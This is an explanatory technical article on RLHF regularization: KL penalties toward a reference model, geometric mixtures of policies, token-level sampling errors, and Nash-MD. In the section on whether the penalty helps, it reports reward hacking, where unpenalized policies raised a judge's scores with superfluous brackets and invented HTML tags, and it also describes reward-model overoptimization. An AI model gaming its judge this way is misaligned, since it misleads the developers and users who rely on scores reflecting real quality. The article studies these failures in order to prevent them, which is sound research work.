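# Geometric mixtures with a reference policy as a way to keep training data near trusted behavior

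## Policies, reference models and the reason for staying close to one

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling from them. After training it on a large body of human writing, developers usually train it further on its own responses. A judge scores the responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many updates, the model can drift into producing text unlike anything people have checked. To limit this, developers usually keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference model, and hold the model in training near it. One way to do this is with a geometric mixture, which raises each model's probabilities to a power and multiplies the results.

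### A language model as a policy

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text it has written so far, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they would stay the same if 5 were added to all three logits.

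The model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws one that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are responses. Below, π(y) is the probability that the current policy, the model in training, gives to response y, and μ(y) is the probability that the reference policy gives to it. Both depend on the prompt, which the notation omits. In most recipes, μ is the saved model from which π started training.

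### The training loop, and why drift feeds on itself

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) established a three-step pipeline with the InstructGPT models, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describes the basic pipeline in the same steps. In the first step, developers train a model to follow instructions. In the second, the model writes pairs of responses to the same prompt, people mark the better response in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these marks to give any response a single number r(y). Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the gap is 1, the person has a 73% chance of preferring the response with the higher reward.

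In the third step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated policy. Other judges can replace the reward model, such as a preference model that compares two responses directly, a language model with grading instructions, or a program that checks a final answer.

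The reward model learned from the starting model's responses, but every turn of the loop moves the policy away from them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that when a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, its best fit to the starting model's responses generally differs from its best fit to the current policy's, even with unlimited comparisons. In the paper's two-dimensional toy task, the reward model ranked actions from the initial policy accurately but lost accuracy as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

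Errors then compound. If the judge overrates some quirk of style, the update makes the quirk more common, so the next batch is further from the comparisons that people made, and the judge is even less reliable there. Optimization also favors outputs that the judge overrates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if a score merely correlates with quality in the training data, strong optimization can select the examples where the correlation fails.

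Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The policy's divergence from its starting point grew throughout training, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty on divergence.

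### KL divergence

Holding a policy near a reference takes a measure of distance. Researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/μ(y)), summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence of π from μ is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under π than under μ. It is zero when the two policies assign every response the same probability and positive otherwise.

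Let the three-token model above be μ, and suppose that training raises the logit of "maybe" from 0 to 3, which gives π.

| Token | μ | π | log(π/μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.665 | 0.245 | −1 |
| no | 0.245 | 0.090 | −1 |
| maybe | 0.090 | 0.665 | +2 |

Weighting the last column by π gives KL(π‖μ) = 0.665 × 2 − 0.245 − 0.090, or about 1.00. For KL(μ‖π), the signs in that column flip and the weights come from μ, which gives 0.665 + 0.245 − 0.090 × 2, or about 0.73.

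The order of the arguments matters a lot in practice. KL(π‖μ), the version in most training objectives, grows large when π often produces something that μ hardly ever would, but it only lightly penalizes π for ceasing to produce things that μ would. If a policy π always answered "yes", KL(π‖μ) would be only 0.41, while KL(μ‖π) would be infinite.

### The penalized objective and its solution

The standard way to use the divergence is to subtract it from the reward. In the notation of Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

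E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π‖μ).

Here E[r(y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from π, and τ, a positive number that the developer picks, sets the price of each unit of divergence. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each response by C, the total over all responses, makes the probabilities add to one. Substituting the definition of π* into the objective gives τ log C − τ · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

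Suppose that in the three-token example "maybe" has a reward of 3, the other tokens have a reward of 0, and τ = 1. Multiplying a token's probability by exp(r/τ) is the same as adding r/τ to its logit, so π* is the π in the table. Its average reward is 2.00 and its divergence penalty is 1.00, which leaves a net value of 1.00. Staying at μ would give a net value of 0.27. Always answering "maybe" would give a reward of 3 but a penalty of 2.41, for a net value of 0.59. Raising τ to 3 strengthens the penalty, so the logit of "maybe" rises by only 1 and its probability reaches 0.21, compared with 0.665 at τ = 1.

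The solution therefore reweights the reference, so a response that is rare under μ needs a large reward to become common. If one response is a million times rarer than another under μ, its reward must be about 14τ higher for the two to become equally likely. This helps protect against a faulty judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting the consequences of reward errors as the penalty's main purpose, but also proves that the penalty can fail when the errors are extreme enough. The penalty is also meant to preserve variety, since without it a policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

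No one can compute C for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Training therefore only approximates π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common algorithms only approximate it, and that the objective is the same whether the reward reflects human preference or a check for correctness.

Whether the penalty helps seems to depend mostly on the judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with a small language model as judge. True accuracy began at 37.5%, then fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. In such unpenalized runs, the team saw policies get higher scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented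 HTML tags. The gap was much narrower for a model a third the size, which reached 20.7% without the penalty and 24.2% with it, over three runs each. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the penalty did not help the larger model (72.4% with it, 72.9% without) and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by about eight points. Some recent training recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, accordingly drop the penalty where rules supply the reward.

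Gao and colleagues found less benefit in 2022. In their setup, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence from the initial policy, the penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

How far a policy can safely move from the reference also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call a preset limit on divergence from the reference the "consensus recipe" and ask how large the limit should be when the reward model is trained on M comparisons. They conclude that it should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In their experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward closely followed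 the predicted curve (the square root of log M). The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and used a large reward model in place of people, so the rule still needs to be tested with human judges and a policy in training.

### Four standard training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to assign higher probability to example responses, typically written by skilled people. It comes early in most training recipes, and the resulting model commonly serves as the reference policy μ.

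In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure described above, a reward model learns from human comparisons, and the policy then learns to maximize the reward model's score under a KL penalty. Many versions update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that also limits how far the policy moves in each update.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above into r(y) = τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) + τ log C, so the policy itself implies a reward. The unknown C cancels when the reward of a rejected response is subtracted from that of a preferred one. This leaves a classification problem that developers can solve on a fixed set of comparisons without generating new text.

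*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question (64 in that work) and reinforces each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. This removes the extra network that PPO needs to estimate a baseline. The original version of GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the training loss.

### Three places to act

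A KL penalty acts on the objective. It lets the policy move anywhere but lowers its score as it moves further from μ. Developers can also change where the training responses come from. A regularized sampler draws some or all of them from a blend of π and μ, so that the judge sees more text of the kind it was trained on. Calandriello and colleagues list this as a separate design choice. Ordinary RLHF and DPO lack it, and it can be combined with a penalty. It changes what the policy learns from but does not guarantee that the policy itself stays near μ.

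The remaining option is to leave training as it is and change the model that people use. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) combine the logits of the reference and trained models at each token during generation. The developer can then adjust the strength of the pull toward μ without retraining, but must run both models at once, which doubles the time and memory. Averaging the two models' parameters into a single model avoids the extra time and memory, but somewhat reduced quality in their tests.

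### The reference policy and the trusted policy

All of these methods measure closeness to μ, a particular set of saved parameters. But people usually have grounds to trust something else, such as the conduct of the careful demonstrators whose answers the model learned to imitate. That conduct is the trusted policy, and μ at best approximates it. Calandriello and colleagues describe the reference as typically acceptable in some respects but not all.

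The reference policy and the trained model can behave very differently. Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card. With the blend set entirely to the reference, it listed steps, and with the trained model alone, it warned about the legal consequences. In that case, giving μ more weight made the answer more harmful.

The reference is sometimes a substitute for another model. When the model that produced a set of comparisons is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute for μ on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch with the original model but does not remove it.

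The reference policy can also change during training. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces μ with the current policy at the start of each round and retrains the reward model on fresh samples. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in the ideal case with an unchanged reward, each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/τ), so three rounds at τ = 3 give exactly the same result as one round at τ = 1. Developers still have a reason to reset the reference. In the same work, resets raised a one-billion-parameter summarizer's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold reward model. After resets, however, a small divergence from the latest reference is not evidence that the policy is still close to the model people originally examined.

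## What a geometric mixture of two policies is

The geometric mixture of the current policy π and the reference policy μ gives each response y the probability

m(y) = π(y)^(1−w) · μ(y)^w / Z, where Z = Σ π(y)^(1−w) · μ(y)^w, summed over all responses y.

The mixing weight w runs from 0, where the mixture is π, to 1, where it is μ. At w = 0.5, the numerator is the square root of the product of the two probabilities. Dividing by the normalizer Z makes the mixture's probabilities sum to 1. For w strictly between 0 and 1, Z equals 1 when the two policies are identical and is smaller otherwise, because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary weighted average of the same two numbers.

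In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) trained a language model against responses from such a mixture, using a method they call Nash-MD. The construction is older, and machine-learning researchers also call it a product of experts.

### Why multiply the probabilities

Suppose a developer wants a single policy p that stays close to both π and μ, and measures the total distance as

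(1−w) · KL(p‖π) + w · KL(p‖μ).

Writing out the two divergences and collecting the logarithms gives

Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / (π(y)^(1−w) · μ(y)^w) ) = KL(p‖m) − log Z.

The right-hand side follows because the inner denominator is Z · m(y). Since log Z does not depend on p, and KL(p‖m) reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals m, the geometric mixture is the unique policy with the smallest total distance. That distance is −log Z, so a small Z indicates that no policy can be close to both of the policies being mixed.

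*Complementing reinforcement learning with SFT through logit averaging* (Gan and Zhu, 2026) derives the same result for a single token. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) uses the identity in the other direction. Penalizing a policy in the training objective for diverging from both its previous version and the base model is equivalent to one KL penalty toward a geometric mixture of those two models.

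The arithmetic mixture, (1−w) · π(y) + w · μ(y), minimizes (1−w) · KL(π‖p) + w · KL(μ‖p), which is the same kind of sum with the KL arguments reversed. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places both mixtures in one family of averages and calls the geometric one consensus-seeking and the arithmetic one coverage-seeking. The labels fit because, with these argument orders, the geometric mixture gives low probability to any output that is improbable under either policy, while the arithmetic mixture includes every output that either policy produces.

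### Averaging the logits

The geometric mixture is easy to compute when choosing a single token. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. The weighted average of the two models' log probabilities therefore equals the weighted average of their logits minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence and use it to blend models during generation.

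In the earlier three-token example, the logits of "yes", "no" and "maybe" were 2, 1 and 0 under μ and 2, 1 and 3 under π. At w = 0.5 the average logits are 2, 1 and 1.5, and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. Taking the square root of the product of each token's two probabilities, then dividing by the sum of these square roots, gives the same numbers.

Averaging logits requires the two models to share a vocabulary. A reference that is an earlier checkpoint of the same model always does.

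### Distance from the reference

The mixture's divergence from μ falls steadily as w rises. To see why, let L(y) = log(π(y)/μ(y)) and s = 1−w, so that m(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(s · L(y)). Then

KL(m‖μ) = s · E[L] − log Z,

where E[L] is the average of L over responses drawn from m. The derivative of log Z with respect to s is E[L], and the derivative of E[L] is the variance of L. Two terms cancel, and what remains is s times the variance. In terms of w,

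d KL(m‖μ) / dw = −(1−w) · Var(L).

This variance is never negative, and if the two policies can produce the same responses, it is zero only when they are identical. So the mixture's divergence from μ keeps falling as w increases, from KL(π‖μ) at w = 0 to zero at w = 1. By the same argument, its divergence from π keeps rising.

An example with three possible responses shows how geometric mixing differs from arithmetic mixing. The reference gives a plain response 90% of the time, a better one 9.9% of the time and a harmful one 0.1% of the time. After training, π gives these responses 10%, 50% and 40% of the time, perhaps because the judge overrates the harmful one.

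| w | Plain (geometric) | Better (geometric) | Harmful (geometric) | KL from μ (geometric) | Harmful (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 2.99 | 40.0% |
| 0.25 | 29.1% | 55.9% | 15.0% | 1.39 | 30.0% |
| 0.5 | 55.3% | 41.0% | 3.7% | 0.45 | 20.1% |
| 0.75 | 77.3% | 22.1% | 0.7% | 0.07 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |

At w = 0.5, the square roots of the products are 0.300, 0.222 and 0.020. Their sum, Z, is 0.542, and dividing each by Z gives the middle row. The harmful response has a probability of 3.7%, compared with about 20% in the arithmetic mixture, whose divergence from μ is 1.10. The better response has a probability of 41%, compared with 30% in the arithmetic mixture, because both policies give it a fair amount of probability. At w = 0.25, its probability is higher than under either policy alone.

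### The near-veto and its costs

In an arithmetic mixture, a response keeps at least 1−w times its probability under π, however unlikely it is under μ. The geometric mixture has no such minimum. If the reference assigned the harmful response a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, its probability in the geometric mixture at w = 0.5 would drop from 3.7% to 0.12%, while its probability in the arithmetic mixture would stay at 20%. As Chan and colleagues note, a response with zero probability under either model also has zero probability in the geometric mixture.

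A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so in practice a low probability under either model can make a response very unlikely in the mixture but can't rule it out. The size of this effect depends on w. Making a response ten times rarer under μ divides the numerator by 10^w, which is 3.2 at w = 0.5 but only 1.3 at w = 0.1. In the table, the mixture at w = 0.5 still produces the harmful response 37 times as often as the reference does.

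The near-veto applies to any response that is rare under μ, regardless of its quality. Suppose the better response were as rare under μ as the harmful one, at 0.1% each. At w = 0.5, the better response's share would fall from 50% under π to 6.2%, and the harmful response would get 5.6%. An arithmetic mixture would leave the better response at 25%. Training is supposed to discover good responses that the starting model seldom gave, and a geometric mixture suppresses these as strongly as it suppresses new harmful ones.

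The current policy can also make a behavior rare in the mixture. If training has made a refusal very unlikely under π, the geometric mixture will rarely refuse, even if the reference usually would. An arithmetic mixture at w = 0.5 would refuse at least half as often as the reference.

When the policies disagree about nearly everything, the mixture can also put most of its probability on a response that neither policy favors. Suppose π gives response A 99% of the time and response B one time in a million, μ does the reverse, and both give response C 1% of the time. At w = 0.5, C has 83% of the mixture's probability. The normalizer Z is only 0.012 in this example, and a value that low is a reason to distrust the result.

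### Logit averaging against probability averaging

Gan and Zhu compared the two averages on models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They mixed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a reference fine-tuned on worked examples, and tested each mixture on 500 school mathematics problems. The format rate is the share of responses that follow the required answer template. The solve rate is the share that follow the template and reach the right answer.

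| w | Solved, logits | Solved, probabilities | Format, logits | Format, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 0.6% | 32.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 50.4% | 3.0% | 80.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 47.2% | 89.2% | 75.0% |
| 0.6 | 47.6% | 50.6% | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.8 | 45.4% | 44.0% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 39.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

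At its peak, logit averaging solved 55.6% of problems and followed the format 89.2% of the time. Probability averaging peaked at 50.6% solved, and followed the format 88.4% of the time. The fine-tuned reference alone solved 39.8% and followed the format 90.8% of the time. The chat model scored zero at w = 0 because it failed to use the template, so the score is little evidence of its mathematical ability. Both mixtures seem to combine the chat model's reasoning with the reference's formatting.

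The difference is clearest at low weights. At w = 0.4, logit averaging solved 50.4% of the problems and probability averaging 3.0%. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan and Zhu evaluate models by always taking the most probable token. If they did so here, that would explain the sudden jump in the probability columns between 0.4 and 0.5. When each model is nearly certain of a different token, probability averaging picks the token of whichever model has more than half the weight, whereas logit averaging can pick the more certain model's token even if that model has less than half.

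The five-point gap between the peaks is weaker evidence. With 500 problems, each rate has a standard error of about two points, the same problems were used both to find and to measure the peaks, and probability averaging was ahead at w = 0.6. But when Gan and Zhu trained a three-billion-parameter model with each kind of mixture at w = 0.5, logit averaging began about 11 points ahead and then stayed 2 to 5 points ahead.

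Gan and Zhu must have averaged the probabilities token by token, because an arithmetic mixture over whole responses could not have beaten 39.8% in their experiment. Chan and colleagues prove that such a mixture's expected accuracy equals the weighted average of the two models' accuracies. A geometric mixture does not have this limit. Chan and colleagues tested mixtures of two prompts for the same model, with equal weights. On grade-school mathematics, Phi-4 scored 15.4% and 5.3% with the separate prompts, 33.1% with the geometric mixture and 3.9% with the arithmetic one. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.8% and 84.8% with the separate prompts and 77.2% with the geometric mixture. On multiple-choice questions, the geometric mixture never beat the better prompt.

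### From single tokens to whole responses

The formula for m treats a response as one choice from a list, but a language model writes one token at a time, and Z sums over every response it could write. A program can sample from an arithmetic mixture without computing this sum by picking π or μ at random and using it to write the whole response. Munos and colleagues point out that this method doesn't work for the geometric mixture.

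The obstacle is that the right probability for the next token depends on everything that might follow. After a partial response h, the sequence-level mixture gives the next token a a probability proportional to

π(a|h)^(1−w) · μ(a|h)^w · F(h,a).

Here π(a|h) is the probability that π assigns to a after h, and F(h,a) is a sum over every possible continuation after a. Each term in the sum is the product of the two models' probabilities for that continuation, raised to the same powers. F is 1 if the models assign identical probabilities to the continuations and close to 0 if they assign very different ones. Computing F would require scoring every continuation with both models.

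The token-level mixture leaves F out. At each step, the program runs both models on the text so far, averages their logits, applies the softmax, draws a token and appends it. Munos and colleagues trained with this mixture, noted that it differs from the one in their theory, and left analyzing the difference to future work.

The difference has an exact form. At step t, the token-level mixture divides by its own normalizer Z_t, the sum of π^(1−w) · μ^w over the possible next tokens. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a response with T tokens:

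q(y) = π(y)^(1−w) · μ(y)^w / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T).

The sequence-level mixture has the same numerator but a single Z below it, so

q(y) / m(y) = Z / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T).

Alami and colleagues show that the product in the denominator does not generally equal Z, because each Z_t depends on the tokens already chosen, so the product varies from one response to another. Each Z_t is 1 where the models agree about the next token and less than 1 where they disagree. The product is therefore smallest for the responses with the most disagreement, and the token-level mixture gives those responses too much weight. The error compounds with length. If Z_t is 0.99 at each of 500 tokens, the product is 0.0066, and the token-level mixture overweights that response by a factor of about 150 relative to one on which the models agree at every token.

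Sequence-level and token-level mixtures can differ even when responses are only two tokens long. Suppose two models each produce a or b first with equal probability. After a, they give the same probabilities for the next token. After b, one model produces x 99% of the time and the other produces y 99% of the time. At w = 0.5, the responses that begin with a have a total weight of 0.5, and those that begin with b have a total weight of 0.5 × 2 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or 0.0995. Z is the sum of these weights, 0.5995, so the sequence-level mixture produces b first 16.6% of the time. The token-level mixture averages two identical sets of logits at the first step, so it produces b 50% of the time. It then gives x and y equal probability, so half of its responses are ones that one of the two models would produce only 0.5% of the time.

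The token-level mixture can even be further from the reference than the current policy is. Suppose the prompt is a dangerous question. The reference refuses half the time and otherwise almost always gives a harmless answer. The current policy refuses 90% of the time, but when it answers, the answer is almost always harmful. The first token determines whether the policy refuses, the second determines what kind of answer it gives, and w is 0.5.

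| Policy | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer | KL from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference μ | 50% | 49.95% | 0.05% | 0 |
| Current policy π | 90% | 0.001% | 10% | 1.06 |
| Sequence-level mixture | 98.6% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.69 |
| Token-level mixture | 75% | 6.0% | 19.0% | 1.31 |

Mixing in the reference token by token nearly doubles the rate of harmful answers. At the first token, the reference makes answering more likely, because it would have answered harmlessly. At the second token, the current policy is nearly certain to choose the harmful answer, and this outweighs the reference's preference for a harmless one. The sequence-level mixture takes both steps into account and mostly refuses. So divergence from μ is guaranteed to fall as w rises under the sequence-level mixture, but may not under the token-by-token mixture.

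These numbers are deliberately extreme. When the policies are close, 1 − Z_t is roughly w(1−w) times the KL divergence between them at that token, so the gap is small early in training or when w is small. The gap matters most for long responses and for policies that have drifted far apart.

Chan and colleagues compared the token-level and sequence-level products in GPT-2. To find people who are both physicists and authors, they multiplied the probabilities of completions under the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", without taking roots. The token-level product put too much weight on generic completions such as "a great guy", whose early tokens are likely under both prompts, and too little on "Carl Sagan". They then scored the same 200 completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with those scores was 0.958 for the sequence-level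 product and 0.090 for the token-level product.

### Attempts at better sampling

In principle, a program can sample exactly from the sequence-level mixture by rejection. It draws a response from the arithmetic mixture, accepts it with probability π(y)^(1−w) · μ(y)^w divided by its arithmetic-mixture probability, and otherwise tries again. The overall acceptance rate is Z, so each accepted response takes an average of 1/Z drafts. This is about two drafts in the three-response example. For 500-token responses, it is about 150 drafts if Z_t is 0.99 throughout, and more than 100 billion if Z_t is 0.95.

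Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to correct the token-level mixture during generation. The program generates several responses in parallel, extending each with a token from the token-level mixture. After each token, it multiplies that response's weight by Z_t, the factor that the token-level mixture leaves out. When the weights become too uneven, it drops low-weight responses and copies high-weight ones. At the end, it picks a response with probability proportional to its weight. In the a-or-b example, responses through b end with a weight of 0.199 and responses through a with a weight of 1, which brings the share of b back to 16.6% when there are many responses.

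The correction is only approximate with a limited number of drafts, but Chan and colleagues found that quality leveled off at around 10 to 25 drafts. Some task gains were modest. When Phi-4 sorted words, accuracy rose from 26.2% with the token-level mixture to 28.5% with ten drafts, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Llama-3.1-8B alone took 0.33 seconds per task, compared with 1.93 seconds with the token-level mixture, 4.62 with ten drafts and 19.54 with 75. The experiments covered short tasks with checkable answers and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about long, open-ended responses.

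Alami and colleagues made a more direct attempt to use the sequence-level mixture in training. They used a generative flow network, which trains a model to produce each output with probability proportional to a given score, and set the score to π(y)^(1−w) · μ(y)^w. This moves the work of handling F into training, and generation needs only one model. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts in each round, but performance got worse from the second round on. They concluded that the fine-tuning procedure needed more work to produce accurate samplers.

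Related research raises a single model's probabilities to a power to make its best answers more common. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that doing this at each token differs from doing it over whole responses, because the token-level version ignores how likely the best continuations are. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the difference to the cause described above, a product of per-step normalizers instead of one global Z. *Power-SMC* (2026) corrects the difference with step-by-step weights, much as Chan and colleagues do for mixtures. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that such samplers fail to match the sequence-level distribution accurately with realistic compute, which is a reason for caution about mixtures too.

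Even the token-level mixture can be inconvenient. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) used a model with averaged parameters in place of the intended geometric mixture, because standard generation software such as vLLM did not support mixing at each token. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, June 2026) still described exact sampling from a geometric mixture as challenging in practice and referred readers to the token-level approximation of Munos and colleagues.

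## Sampling preference data from the mixture

A regularized sampler draws some or all training responses from the geometric mixture of π and μ, and its use is independent of the KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF uses only the penalty, but a developer could also use only the sampler by setting τ to zero. The judge would then evaluate many responses like the reference's, but the objective would no longer penalize π for moving away from μ.

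Nash-MD, the method that introduced this sampler, treats learning from preferences as a game between two policies.

### Preferences as a two-player game

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent, but a reward model can't predict a cycle because it gives each response a single number. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three equally large groups of people. One group always prefers B to A, another A to C, and the last C to B, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. A randomly chosen person then picks B over A, A over C, and C over B two-thirds of the time each, so no response is best. Yet a policy that only maximizes reward always answers A if the group that prefers B to A is slightly smaller than the others, and always answers B if that group is slightly larger.

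A preference model avoids this by comparing two responses directly. It gives P(y≻y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The goal of training is then a policy that does well against any opponent in a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, the policies generate one response each, and the preference model determines each player's chance of winning. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the example, this policy gives each response a probability of one third, and small changes in group sizes change these probabilities only slightly.

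Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

P_τ(π≻π′) = P(π≻π′) − τ · KL(π‖μ) + τ · KL(π′‖μ).

Here P(π≻π′) is the average chance that a response from π beats one from π′. The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium policy, π*, which satisfies

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y≻π*)/τ),

where P(y≻π*) is the win rate of y against responses from π*. This is the RLHF solution with a win rate in place of the reward. The complication is that π* appears on both sides, because how good a response is depends on what it competes with.

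The choice of opponent matters only to the extent that preferences can't be captured by rating each response on a single scale. Koriyama and Liang show that if the score for comparing two responses is a sum of one term for each response, the equilibrium is the same as the RLHF solution. Otherwise, a training method needs a suitable opponent. If π plays against itself, it may circle the equilibrium without reaching it. If it plays only against μ, it may learn to beat μ but few other policies. Nash-MD uses a mixture of π and μ as the opponent.

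### Nash-MD step by step

The "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that repeatedly improve a solution while charging it for moving far from a chosen point. In round t, with a step size η, Nash-MD does the following:

1. Form the geometric mixture m of π and μ, with weight w = ητ on the reference.
2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y≻m).
3. Set the new policy to be proportional to m(y) · exp(η · P(y≻m)).
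4. Repeat with the new policy.

The policy in step 3 maximizes η · P(π≻m) − KL(π‖m). The mixture m is therefore both the opponent that the new policy is optimized to beat and the policy that the KL penalty keeps it near.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The reference policy μ gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and τ is 0.1. Munos and colleagues' theorem uses the step size η = 2/(τ(t+2)) in round t, so the weight on the reference is w = 2/(t+2). In round 0, η is 10 and w is 1, so the mixture is μ. The win rates against μ are 53.3% for A, 41.7% for B and 55.0% for C. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(10 × win rate) and rescaling gives the policy in the second row below.

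| Round t | w | A | B | C | KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 73.9% | 11.5% | 14.6% | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 70.5% | 11.6% | 17.9% | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 68.1% | 12.0% | 19.9% | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 66.4% | 12.4% | 21.2% | 0.012 |
| Equilibrium | | 60.3% | 17.4% | 22.3% | 0 |

The policy at first overshoots the equilibrium probability of A because A does well against the reference. As C becomes more common, A's advantage shrinks and the policy moves back toward the equilibrium.

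### Why it converges

With this schedule, Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

The proof tracks K, the divergence KL(π*‖π) at the start of a round. The earlier formula for the total weighted distance from π and μ, applied to π*, gives

KL(π*‖m) = (1−w) · K + w · KL(π*‖μ) + log Z.

For the mixture itself, that distance is −log Z, so −log Z is at least w · KL(m‖μ). Therefore

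KL(π*‖m) ≤ (1−w) · K + w · [KL(π*‖μ) − KL(m‖μ)].

A standard inequality for mirror descent bounds the divergence after the update:

new K ≤ KL(π*‖m) + η · [1/2 − P(π*≻m)] + 2η².

Since w = ητ, the bracketed terms in the two inequalities add up to η · [1/2 − P_τ(π*≻m)]. This is never positive, because the equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against any opponent in the penalized game. What remains is

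new K ≤ (1−ητ) · K + 2η².

Substituting η = 2/(τ(t+2)) gives the bound by induction. The argument relies on the mixture being the opponent, because with π as the opponent, KL(m‖μ) would not match the opponent's penalty and the terms would not combine in this way.

The result applies to the latest policy, whereas many older methods for solving games guarantee convergence only for an average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a language model. But the theorem assumes exact win rates, an exact sequence-level mixture and a policy whose probabilities can be set separately for every response. Its bound is also very loose. After four rounds of the example, the bound is 160, while the actual divergence is 0.012. Munos and colleagues' language-model experiments used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 training steps. Even if each step were an exact round of Nash-MD, the bound would be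 12.5, which is too large to be much help in judging how close the policy is to the equilibrium.

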